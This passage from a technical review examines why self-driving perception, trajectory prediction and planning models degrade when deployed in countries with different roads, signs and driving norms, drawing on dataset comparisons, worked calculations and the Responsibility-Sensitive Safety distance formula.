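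In these cross-country comparisons, the sensors also differ as well as the country. Waymo's sensors returned about ten times as many laser points per car as those of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports a severe loss of performance when a detector trained on the American Argoverse 2 dataset was tested on nuScenes, and attributes it to differences between the laser sensors. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports very low accuracy when single-camera detectors trained on nuScenes were tested on a robot dataset, where the camera was 0.75 metres above the ground instead of 1.51. A company that takes the same car and sensors abroad would avoid much of this loss, but not the part caused by different vehicles on the roads there.

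### Missing lane markings and unclear road edges

A lane detector on an unmarked road may find no lane lines, or it may mistake a repair seam or a shadow's edge for one. If it finds none, a planner that follows the lane centre has to rely on a map, the road edges or the vehicle ahead. A false line is more dangerous because the planner may follow it towards the edge of the road or into oncoming traffic.

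*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) warns that models that combine images with language can infer lane markings, zebra crossings or traffic signals that are common in their training regions but absent from the image. Its 500 images from Bangladesh include labels for scenes likely to trigger such mistakes. The tests measure whether a model recognises that risk, so they do not show how often models make these mistakes.

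Where drivers ignore lane markings, even correct lane detection can mislead the planner. For example, a detector may correctly find three lanes while vehicles travel in five columns. A system that assigns every vehicle to a lane will put a motorcycle riding on a lane line into one of the two lanes beside it. The system may then treat a small sideways movement as a lane change, or leave the motorcycle out when it checks whether the other lane is free.

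Models can also mislabel the edges of roads. Roads in Cityscapes usually end at a pavement or a barrier, whereas many in the Indian dataset merge into mud or dirt. Varma and colleagues found that models trained on Cityscapes often labelled flat ground beside the road as road, even where it might be unsafe to drive on. A car could then swerve onto a soft verge to avoid another vehicle. If a model instead labelled a usable verge as undrivable, the car could get stuck in front of an oncoming lorry on a narrow road, where local drivers would pull onto the verge to let it pass.

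The Indian labels distinguish the road from flat ground that is physically drivable but unsafe and from ground that is not drivable. Even the network trained with these labels often confused drivable ground, non-drivable ground and vegetation. Ground was also among the hardest classes in *BhopalMLS* (2026), a LiDAR dataset from the Indian city of Bhopal. None of these tests isolates the effect of missing lane markings. Dirt, shadows and unfamiliar surfaces also contributed to the fall in the road score from 92% to 72% in the 2018 comparison.

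### Crowded scenes and hidden road users

Crowding can hide a road user completely, as when a bus blocks the view of a pedestrian stepping out in front of it. It also makes partly visible road users harder to tell apart. Detectors often propose several boxes for the same object, and many remove the duplicates by deleting any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a set amount. In a dense group of motorcycles, this step can delete a real rider's box. The planner then treats that rider's space as free.

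A detector can also report objects that are not there. According to The Drive, Tata's test car braked unnecessarily because so many people and objects were moving around it, and its strict obedience to traffic rules angered more aggressive drivers. It is unclear from the article whether the unnecessary braking was caused by false detections or by a planner that kept too large a margin, and these problems would need different fixes.

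*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (Finkbeiner and Flohr, 2026) tested four detectors in Munich that had been trained on nuScenes. Accuracy fell mainly for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Geometry may account for some of this. A sideways error of 0.3 metres reduces the overlap ratio to 1.5 / 2.1 ≈ 0.71 for a car 1.8 metres wide, but to 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33 for a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide. The Munich sensor was also mounted on a bicycle, so the test changed the viewpoint as well as the city. Further training on automatically generated local labels improved the detectors without manual annotation.

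### Unfamiliar signs and signals

A perception module may overlook a foreign sign, confuse it with a similar sign from the home country, or mistake an advertisement for a sign. The planner would then miss an instruction or follow one that doesn't exist. The 2018 network trained on Indian images still confused billboards with traffic signs.

Larger collections of signs now cover many more countries. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million images in 454 categories. The best model was CLIP, which compares an image with written descriptions instead of learning only from labelled pictures. On test images from the same mix of sources as the training data, it classified 95.3% correctly, compared with 92.6% for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The team then retrained the models without the dataset used for testing and, if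 that dataset came from a single region, without any other images from that region. CLIP also did well in this harder test. But the images were already cropped to the sign, so the tests did not measure whether the models could find a small or half-hidden sign in a busy street.

Another approach gives the system a catalogue of official sign designs. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a method that finds the catalogue entries most similar to a sign in the image, then has a language model choose among them. The method needs no training on labelled road images. A developer could in principle switch to another country's catalogue, but the experiments used signs from Ohio, and faded or hand-painted signs may not resemble any official design. The planner also needs the right local rule for a sign to make use of recognising it.

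### Open-vocabulary and foundation models

Open-vocabulary models replace the fixed list of classes with words the user supplies. One part of the model converts each image patch into a list of numbers, another does the same for each class name, and the model assigns each patch to the name whose numbers are most similar. So a developer can add "auto-rickshaw" without retraining, provided the model has learned to associate the word with the vehicle's appearance.

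This flexibility helps with unusual objects. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) reports that two open-vocabulary models, Grounding DINO and OmDet, outperformed a conventional detector on objects rarely seen in streets. A third, YOLO-World, was much weaker on small objects. Grounding DINO also did worse with several search terms combined than with each used separately, a drawback for a car that must look for dozens of vehicle types at once.

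Training on street scenes can matter more for performance on unfamiliar roads than training with a large vocabulary. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, tested a model trained on 118,000 general photographs with 171 labels. Its average IoU on three driving datasets was about 32%, although its training labels included 17 of the 19 test classes. The same design trained on 2,975 Cityscapes street images with seven labels reached 49.3%.

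The team found that unfamiliar conditions disrupt the matching of image patches to words. For example, the pattern for "sky" spread into unrelated parts of the picture, and later processing spread the errors further. Their method limits how far a wrong match can spread, and it raised the average to 55.8%. On a broader set of tests with 58 classes, it scored 53.2%, compared with 50.0% for the original design. The tests mix geography with weather, lighting and roadworks, and do not include the India Driving Dataset. They also do not compare the method with a locally trained model, so it is unknown how much of the cross-country gap it closes.

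Foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets and then adapt to a task, give a modest advantage in the Bhopal data. After further training on local labels, the best one reached an average IoU of 72.1%, compared with 68.0% for a network trained from scratch. This gain came on top of local data, so it does not show that foundation models can do without such data. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for unfamiliar settings, credits foundation models with significant progress but also calls for tests of complete driving systems.

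### Why accurate detection does not correct a norm shift

Suppose the perception system identifies a scooter behind a bus and measures its position to within a few centimetres. Riders in the source country usually stay behind the bus, but those in the target country often squeeze through the one-metre gap between the bus and the ego vehicle. A predictor trained in the source country will predict that the scooter stays where it is, and the planner may close the gap just as the rider enters it.

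Let d be the share of scooters that the system detects and m the share of detected scooters whose next move it mispredicts. If every undetected scooter also counts as an error, then

total error = (1 − d) + d · m.

With invented values of 80% for the detection rate d and 60% for the error rate after detection m, the total error is 68%. Even perfect detection would reduce it only to 60%, because better perception raises d but does not reduce m, which is the rate that a norm shift changes.

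In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on driving videos from China, then tested it on videos from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. It correctly classified important road users in 83% to 84% of cases, but chose the same manoeuvre as the recorded driver in only 12% to 13%. The same model trained on videos from all regions scored 86% and 29.5% on these tasks, using a mixed test set.

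It is unclear how much of the China-trained model's low manoeuvre score abroad came from the change of country, because software produced the labels and the paper gives no score for the model on Chinese roads. The weakness was in choosing the manoeuvre rather than in every part of planning, since the model's combined planning score, which also covers the path over the next few seconds, was higher abroad than that of the model trained on all regions, although the test sets differed.

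Local rules, like local habits, can change what a car should do in a given scene. *GeoDrive-Bench* collects scenes that look alike but call for different actions in different countries. Even a perfect detector could return nearly the same list of objects for two such scenes, and a planner that used only that list would choose the same action in both.

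## Prediction: what other road users are expected to do

A trajectory predictor is the model in the prediction module that makes the forecasts. It can give the planner a wrong forecast even when the perception output is correct.

### How a trajectory predictor works

The input is road users' recent tracks and a map, which in Navarro and colleagues' formulation includes lane locations and the connections between lanes. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted several public datasets to one format and tested three predictors on them. Each predictor received two seconds of tracks and the map within 100 metres, redrawn from the viewpoint of the vehicle whose movement it had to forecast. It returned six possible paths for the next six seconds, with a probability for each.

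A model needs to predict more than one possible path for a road user. A driver who approaches a T-junction without indicating may turn left or right, and averaging the two turns gives a path straight ahead, off the road. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses the T-junction as an example of uncertainty about the future that remains however much a model has learned. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of relevant training data, so recordings from a new city can reduce it.

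Like an imitation planner, a predictor learns to assign higher probability to what people in the recordings did, so it estimates p(y|x) for the source domain.

### Displacement error, miss rate and calibration

Displacement error is the distance in metres between a predicted position and the true one. For a forecast of T steps, with predicted positions ŷ and true positions y,

average displacement error = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

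final displacement error = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖.

When a predictor returns several paths, researchers usually score only the one closest to the path actually taken and call the results minADE and minFDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends more than two metres from the true position.

These scores ignore the probabilities the predictor assigns to its paths, so it could give the correct path a probability of 1% and still score perfectly. Feng and colleagues therefore report the Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability of the best path.

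A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. The same model can be well calibrated in one country and badly calibrated in another.

### How the source country affects a forecast

Lane maps influence the probabilities a predictor assigns to possible futures. If vehicles in the training data nearly always follow lanes, the predictor will assign little probability to a motorcycle riding between two lanes or against the traffic. Unfamiliar layouts also cause errors. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the QCNet predictor at a roundabout. The version trained on Argoverse 2, an American dataset with few roundabouts, had trouble keeping its predicted paths on the road. The version trained on the team's own, mainly German data predicted them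 accurately.

Demmler and colleagues also added speed limits and stop lines to the map, including virtual lines where a driver must give way before turning left across oncoming traffic, but accuracy did not improve. They suggest that the network either inferred this information from the basic map and tracks or could not use it. The give-way lines also don't show how many drivers actually yield.

A predictor also depends on which classes of road user it distinguishes. Demmler and colleagues reduced 25 object types to five to match the Argoverse 2 format. A developer in Chennai who used that scheme would have to group auto-rickshaws with other road users, much as a detector with a fixed list of classes does.

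The predictor's input usually does not include yielding rates. The predictor learns them from the recordings and stores them in its parameters, where an engineer cannot simply look them up and change them.

### When the yielding rate changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of drivers in the home country yield to a merging car and 60% do so in the target country. A predictor that keeps the home rate forecasts 10 refusals in 100 merges, but the car meets 40. The predictor may model both yielding and refusing accurately and be wrong only about how often each happens.

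The usual scores can fail to reflect this at all. Suppose the predictor returns one path for yielding and one for refusing, and the path matching the driver's choice always ends 0.5 metres from the driver's actual final position. The minFDE is then 0.5 metres and the miss rate is zero in both countries.

The Brier-minFDE does rise. For a true yielding rate q and a predicted rate p, the average penalty is

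q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p².

With p = 0.9, this is 0.09 at home and 0.33 in the target country, so the score rises from 0.59 to 0.83. Most of the increase occurs because a 60–40 choice is harder to forecast than a 90–10 choice. A predictor using the true rate of 60% would still score 0.74. Using the wrong rate adds the remaining 0.09.

Scoring the most probable path instead would give a large error whenever a driver unexpectedly refused to yield, but averaging over all test cases can hide how much more common refusals have become. Suppose that this path ends 0.5 metres from the truth when the driver yields and 10 metres away when the driver refuses, and that refusals rise from 10% of merges at home to 40% in the target country. The average final error in merges then rises from 1.45 to 4.3 metres. If merges make up 2% of the test cases and the average error in all others is 1 metre, the overall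 average rises only from 1.01 to 1.07 metres.

Real test sets also consist mostly of easy cases. In the three datasets that Feng and colleagues used for their main comparison, 54% to 68% of trajectories were straight. Averaging the error over time can make it look even smaller, because a driver who will yield and one who will refuse may move almost identically for the first second or two. A developer could detect the change by evaluating merges separately and comparing the predicted yielding rate with the observed one.

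### Transfer between datasets and cities

Feng and colleagues trained each predictor on one dataset and tested it on all three. The table gives the Brier-minFDE (lower is better) for MTR, the largest of the three models. For the last row, MTR was trained on the three datasets together.

| Training data | Number of trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
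| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On Waymo data, the model trained on nuScenes had about three and a half times the error of the model trained on Waymo. Such increases in error don't isolate the effect of national driving norms, because moving a model from Argoverse 2 to Waymo also more than doubled its error, and both of those datasets come entirely from American cities. The datasets also differ in their sensors, annotation and choice of scenes. The tests covered only vehicles, so they didn't measure forecasts for pedestrians.

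To remove some of these differences, the team took 10,000 samples from each of three cities in the nuPlan dataset and repeated the test with a smaller model, AutoBot.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every model did best in its own city. The Singapore model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left. But the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, so moving to another country did not always hurt performance more than moving within one. Road layout may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues, who adapted a planner from Boston to Singapore, hypothesise that much of the difference in how best to drive in each city comes from the map. If they are right, some of the drop in performance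 in tests like these comes from unfamiliar roads, and a new map would help more than new observations of drivers.

### The Shifts dataset

Malinin and colleagues built a test of whether a predictor's uncertainty rises when its forecasts get worse. The motion-prediction part of their dataset contains 600,000 scenes recorded by test cars from Yandex, a Russian technology company. In each scene, the predictor receives five seconds of tracks and must forecast the next five. The training data came from Moscow. The development set for unfamiliar conditions came from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel, and the final test set came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan.

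The team trained ensembles, groups of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. An ensemble of five imitation models had a minADE of 0.78 metres on new Moscow scenes and 1.01 metres in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, an increase of 30%. Its minFDE rose by 39%, from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. In the three places used for development, its minADE was only 16% higher than in Moscow. Weather accounts for an unknown part of these increases, because the team removed rain and snow from the Moscow scenes but not from the others.

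The ensemble's uncertainty was useful for ranking individual forecasts, because it was usually higher where the error was larger. Malinin and colleagues replaced forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the error that remained at each stage. On the combined test set, the average error, weighted by the probability of each path, was 1.08 metres before any replacements. Averaged over all stages, the remaining error was 0.26 metres, compared with about 0.54 metres if forecasts had been replaced in random order.

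The same uncertainty scores barely distinguished Moscow from the other places. The models scored between 49% and 53% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future may be so uncertain in every scene that the added uncertainty from a new place does not stand out.

A norm shift could be even harder to notice this way. An ensemble signals unfamiliarity when its members disagree, but models trained on the same Moscow recordings would all learn roughly the same yielding rate. At a familiar-looking merge in Tel Aviv, they could all predict a 90% chance that the other driver yields, and all be wrong. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) adds a term to the training objective on the Shifts data that is meant to make uncertainty higher where error is higher. That term can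 only use errors on the training data, which does not include drivers in another country refusing to yield.

### Newer comparisons between countries

A comparison of German and Hong Kong motorways comes closer to isolating driving behaviour. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, used drone recordings from the same company in both places. Their model received one second of positions for a vehicle and up to eight neighbours, then predicted whether the vehicle would change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane, within the next four seconds. The team mirrored the Hong Kong data because traffic there drives on the left, and excluded sharper bends and vehicles on slip roads.

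On German roads, the model trained there was right in 85.4% of cases, compared with 82.0% for the model trained in Hong Kong. On Hong Kong roads, the local model was right in 75.6% of cases and the German one in 71.9%. Using the foreign model lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on either set of roads. Always predicting that the vehicle would stay in its lane would have scored about 50%. The paper's abstract compares 85.4% with 71.9%, but most of that difference arises because both models were less accurate in Hong Kong.

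German vehicles also drove faster, so De Cristofaro and colleagues retrained the models using only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s. The advantage of local training grew to 7.4 points in Germany but shrank to 0.8 in Hong Kong. They conclude that speed does not explain the loss. The German result fits that conclusion better than the Hong Kong one does. They leave open whether the remaining difference comes from driving style or from the roads and traffic conditions.

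Demmler and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they moved QCNet from American city streets to their own dataset, which includes rural roads and speeds of up to 150 km/h. On that dataset, QCNet had a minFDE of 1.37 metres and a miss rate of 20% after training on Argoverse 2, compared with 0.69 metres and 7% after training on the dataset itself. The data came mainly from Stuttgart, with the rest from Sunnyvale, California. The team then compared these two places using the same vehicles and map format.

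In Sunnyvale, the Stuttgart-trained model and the Sunnyvale-trained model both had a minFDE of 0.71 metres. In Stuttgart, the Sunnyvale-trained model's minFDE was 1.78 metres, compared with 0.71 for the local model. A predictor moved to another country is therefore not always worse than one trained locally. But the Stuttgart dataset was larger and more evenly split between urban and rural areas, while more of the Sunnyvale data came from highways, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of dataset size, variety and national driving habits.

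### Prediction in dense mixed traffic

Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues published TraPHic, an early predictor designed for dense mixed traffic, in 2018 together with the TRAF dataset. TraPHic does not use lanes. For each road user, it takes three seconds of positions and speeds, the user's size, and a measure of how crowded the surrounding space is. It uses size partly as a guide to manoeuvrability, since a bus cannot turn as sharply as a bicycle.

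The network then processes two groups of neighbours: those in an ellipse around the road user whose movement it is predicting, and those in a smaller half-ellipse ahead, which Chandra and colleagues call the horizon. Training sets how much weight the network gives each neighbour. For a car driver, a motorcycle cutting in ahead should usually matter more than a pedestrian alongside.

On TRAF, TraPHic's average error over five seconds was 0.78 metres. The error of CS-LSTM, an earlier highway predictor, was 2.34 metres with its original settings and 1.15 metres after training on TRAF. Local training therefore roughly halved CS-LSTM's error, and TraPHic's was about a third lower still. TraPHic's focus on the horizon contributed most to its accuracy. Its error was 2.73 metres without special weighting for either group, and 1.22 metres when only the horizon group was weighted.

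TraPHic's specialisation did not help in sparse highway traffic, where its average error was 5.63 metres and the best rival's was 5.16. Its final error on TRAF was still 2.44 metres, several times the gap that stationary two-wheelers in Chennai left in front of them. TraPHic also describes each future position with a single bell-shaped distribution. If a rider may either stop or go, that distribution can spread over the space between the two possible positions, where the rider is unlikely to be.

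Newer predictors also have trouble with such traffic. *HetroD* (2026) tests MTR and Wayformer on drone recordings of many kinds of road user. Versions trained on Waymo or nuScenes generally over-predicted, and the Waymo version of MTR missed subtle interactions between road users in crowded scenes. Part of the drop in performance comes from the change of viewpoint. A drone can follow nearly every road user without interruption, whereas a car's sensors lose track of those that pass behind others. Models trained on drone data transferred better to other drone recordings.

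*FactorJEPA* (2026) contributes 1,000 hours of recordings from 22 cities with dense traffic. Its model predicts a compressed description of the upcoming scene rather than tracks in metres. The description has separate parts for the road layout, the road users and their interactions. This separation lowered the prediction error and helped when information was missing, but made motion harder to extract with a simple calculation. To check whether a scooter will be in a one-metre gap, a planner would still have to convert the description into positions.

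### Does more varied data solve the problem?

A common reply to these results is that predictors need more varied data. Feng and colleagues tested part of this claim by training a separate version of AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each of three datasets. The average prediction error (Brier-minFDE) on the two datasets a version had not trained on was 4.23 for the version trained on Waymo, 4.87 for Argoverse 2 and 5.68 for nuScenes. Since the training sets were the same size, size cannot explain this order. Variety is a plausible explanation, because Waymo has about twice the share of turns and fewer cases that a simple extrapolation of past movement can predict.

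Increasing the Waymo training data 60-fold, to all 1.8 million trajectories, reduced AutoBot's error by only 16% on nuScenes and 20% on Argoverse 2. AutoBot still did better on each dataset when trained on just 30,000 samples from that dataset's own training set. However, AutoBot is a small model, with 1.5 million parameters compared with MTR's 60 million. After training on Waymo, MTR came within 9% of its locally trained version on nuScenes, but its error on Argoverse 2 was still 75% higher.

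MTR did best on nuScenes when trained on all three datasets, with 21% lower error than when trained on nuScenes alone. The error in left turns fell from 4.85 to 2.82, but in the cases that differed most from a simple extrapolation it fell only from 4.25 to 4.20. The combined data did not improve MTR on Waymo. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) reports the same pattern with another model, which improved on nuScenes and on most measures for Argoverse 2 but not on Waymo.

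These combined training sets always included data from the test dataset's own source, so the results show that foreign data can supplement local data, but not whether it can replace it. Demmler and colleagues' results have the same limit. Training on Stuttgart and Sunnyvale together reduced the minFDE in Sunnyvale from 0.71 to 0.58 metres, but the combined set was larger as well as more varied. Collecting enough variety is also expensive. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that motion data require sensors and annotation, whereas developers of language and image models can collect much of their data from the internet.

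Training on varied data may not remove a norm shift if the predictor cannot tell which norm applies. Suppose a developer trains the predictor on equal numbers of merges from the two countries in the earlier example. If the inputs don't indicate the country, the best single estimate of the yielding rate is 75%. The predictor then forecasts 25 refusals in 100 merges, which is too many for the home country and too few for the target country. To predict both rates correctly, it would need the country as an input.

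In some cases, the tracks alone may provide enough information. De Cristofaro and colleagues trained one model on both German and Hong Kong data without country labels, and it scored 86.3% in Germany and 76.0% in Hong Kong, slightly better than the two local models. The model may have been able to tell the two kinds of traffic apart from one second of spacing and movement, or the habits that matter for changing lanes may be compatible. It may be harder to infer from such a short record whether a driver will yield.

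A developer could also choose training data by their similarity to the target. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, computed similarity scores for 24 datasets and found that the scores correlated strongly with how well predictors transferred between the datasets. To score a new country, a developer would first need recordings from its roads.

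## Planning: how learned and rule-based planners fail among unfamiliar drivers

A wrong forecast does harm when the planner acts on it. Among drivers with unfamiliar habits, a planner may move into a gap that it wrongly expects other drivers to open, wait for a gap that never comes, or brake when the drivers behind don't expect it. A change that prevents one of these failures can cause another.

### Entering a gap that other drivers do not open

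Suppose that the ego vehicle joins a main road at 5 m/s, 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The gap stops shrinking when the two speeds match. By then it has shrunk by

lost distance = (initial speed difference)² / (2 · relative acceleration).

If the other driver brakes gently at 1.5 m/s², the relative acceleration is 3 m/s² and the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres, leaving 3.8 metres. If the driver keeps a steady speed, the cars collide after about 2.7 seconds. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² to close the gap, they collide after 1.8 seconds. A planner that relies on its home country's yielding rate, as in the earlier merging example, plans for gentle braking.

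By the time the planner can detect that the other driver will not yield, it has few options left. After one second, a driver holding a steady speed is 3.75 metres away and closing at 3.5 m/s. Braking would raise the closing speed and leave the ego vehicle across the lane. The ego vehicle could still avoid contact by accelerating at just over 1.6 m/s², but it would need more than 4 m/s² if the other driver were speeding up.

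Simulation may not reveal this failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bench4Merge* that most closed-loop simulators control the other vehicles with fixed rules, so those vehicles behave too uniformly to test merging in dense traffic. If the rules always make a vehicle slow down for a car that cuts in, a planner can pass every simulated merge without encountering a vehicle that refuses to yield.

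### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also be too cautious to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. The robot may also make unnecessary manoeuvres, according to *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* by Trautman, Ma and colleagues.

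One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. If a planner knows a rider's speed only to within 1 m/s either way, the rider could be anywhere along a 6-metre stretch of road three seconds later. With enough riders, these stretches cover the whole junction. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

Small risks also add up. If each of n road users independently has a 1% chance of conflicting with a path, the chance of at least one conflict is

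1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each road user independently poses a 1% risk of collision, the risk of at least one collision is 4.9% among five road users and 18% among 20, which is roughly the number in an average frame of the TRAF dataset. A planner that accepts paths with a risk of up to 5% would therefore drive among five road users but stop among 20, even though each one poses the same risk.

Better forecasts may not stop a planner from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* cites earlier work showing that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's exact path, if it doesn't model how people and robots make room for each other. In the earlier left-turn example, an exact forecast made while the car waits would show an unbroken stream of riders, because they steer around the car only once it creeps forward. The planner therefore needs p(y|x, a), the probability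 of the riders' behaviour y given both the scene x and its own action a.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) also found little benefit from exact forecasts when testing PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner introduced earlier. With forecasts that assumed every road user would keep its current velocity, the planner scored 92.84 out of 100 on 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenarios, but 42.52 on interPlan, a set of 80 harder ones that include parked vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Exact forecasts raised the interPlan score only to 46.96, while removing forecasts lowered it to 15.74. Exact forecasts don't help a planner get past a parked van if none of the paths it considers crosses the centre line.

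Trautman and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating human cooperation. But how much room people make for others is a driving norm. A planner that learned from drivers who readily make room would keep moving in a similar city, but it would push into occupied gaps in a city where drivers don't make room. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) warns that modelling the human and the robot independently can make a planner either overcautious or overaggressive. Much of this work concerns robots moving among pedestrians at low speeds. A car that wrongly predicts cooperation has less time to correct the error and can do far more harm.

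### Lawful braking that surprises the driver behind

A planner may stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, or at an amber light, where local drivers would carry on. The driver behind then starts braking later than usual because nothing in the scene suggested a stop. If both vehicles brake equally hard but the follower starts τ seconds later, the gap shrinks by

lost gap = (reduction in speed) · τ.

The median motorcycle gap in the Chennai recordings is 0.49 seconds, or 4.9 metres at 10 m/s. If the car ahead slows from 10 to 6 m/s and the rider reacts one second late, the gap shrinks by 4 metres and the rider just avoids a collision. A 1.5-second delay would use up 6 metres, so the rider would hit the car unless they steered around it. If the car stopped completely, even a one-second delay would use up 10 metres. Riders can keep such short gaps partly because they can usually anticipate what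 the vehicle ahead will brake for.

Unexpected slowing also encourages overtaking. If a motorcyclist riding at 10 m/s passes an automated car travelling at 6 m/s and has to gain 15 metres on it before moving back in, overtaking takes 3.75 seconds. In that time, the motorcycle and an oncoming car at 10 m/s get 75 metres closer to each other. If the automated car had sped up again to 9 m/s after braking, overtaking would take 15 seconds and they would get 300 metres closer. A car that stops for a pedestrian can also hide that pedestrian from a rider who overtakes it.

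In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) accepts that false detections can make a car brake or swerve needlessly. He writes that this will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep safe distances, but many drivers in the Chennai traffic do not. There appear to be no published figures on how often such braking leads to crashes in dense mixed traffic.

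### Compounding error in imitation learning

An imitation planner can turn a small mistake into a large one. It makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the next scene it receives. Let T be the number of decisions and ε the average probability that the planner chooses differently from the human expert in scenes that the expert reaches. J is the total cost of a drive, with each decision costing between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

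J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + T² · ε.

The square comes from two factors of T. The planner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. That mistake can take the car into a scene missing from the recordings, where the planner may get every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them. Multiplying T × ε × T gives T²ε.

For example, a planner that makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds has T = 100. Suppose that ε is 0.001. If errors had no effect on later scenes, the planner would make 0.1 errors on average. If the first error spoiled every later decision, the expected number would be about

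0.001 · (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05.

Over 20 seconds, the first figure doubles to 0.2, while the second roughly quadruples to 20.1. The bounds of 10 and 40 describe the worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do produce quadratic growth.

Growth can be linear if the expert could recover quickly from the planner's mistakes. The bound is then

J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + u · T · ε,

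where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Here ε must be the error rate in scenes that the planner itself reaches. For a car that has drifted 20 centimetres from the lane centre, u is small, because a competent driver corrects the drift in a moment. It is much larger for a car that has entered a junction in front of a bus.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train planners on such scenes. The planner drives, an expert gives the correct action for each scene it reaches, and the developers retrain it on all the data collected so far. Canevaro and colleagues note that the method is hard to use with large sets of recordings, because the expert has to label the new scenes and nobody can ask the original drivers what they would have done.

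An unfamiliar place raises ε from the first decision. In the target country, ε measures how often the planner disagrees with local drivers, and a norm shift causes disagreement even in scenes that look familiar. In the ten-second example, increasing ε from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the bound from 10 to 100. The drive has only 100 decisions, so the bound would hold even if the planner got every one wrong.

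Other drivers can also make recovery harder. At home, a half-second hesitation at a junction may not matter because the next driver leaves the gap open. Elsewhere, a motorcycle may fill the gap and force the car to brake to a stop. The planner must then choose its next action from a position where few of the recorded drivers ever stopped.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

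Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that can limit what a learned planner does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the driver-assistance and automated-driving company Mobileye, presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others. The researchers explain that no system can ensure that a car is never in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other vehicles from hitting it.

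RSS formalises five rules:

- Do not hit the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if this is possible without causing another.

The right-of-way rule covers the merge described earlier, because it requires a car to hold back when another driver clearly won't yield. The planner still has to recognise this in time.

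For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_own) − v_f² / (2 · b_lead),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_lead. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_own or harder until it stops.

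Take two cars at 10 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_own = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 metres during its response time and reaches 13 m/s. It then needs 13² / 8 = 21.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 10² / 16 = 6.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

11.5 + 21.125 − 6.25 = 26.375 metres,

or about 26.4 metres. This is a time gap of 2.6 seconds, more than twice the Chennai median of 1.21 seconds for cars and more than five times that for two-wheelers.

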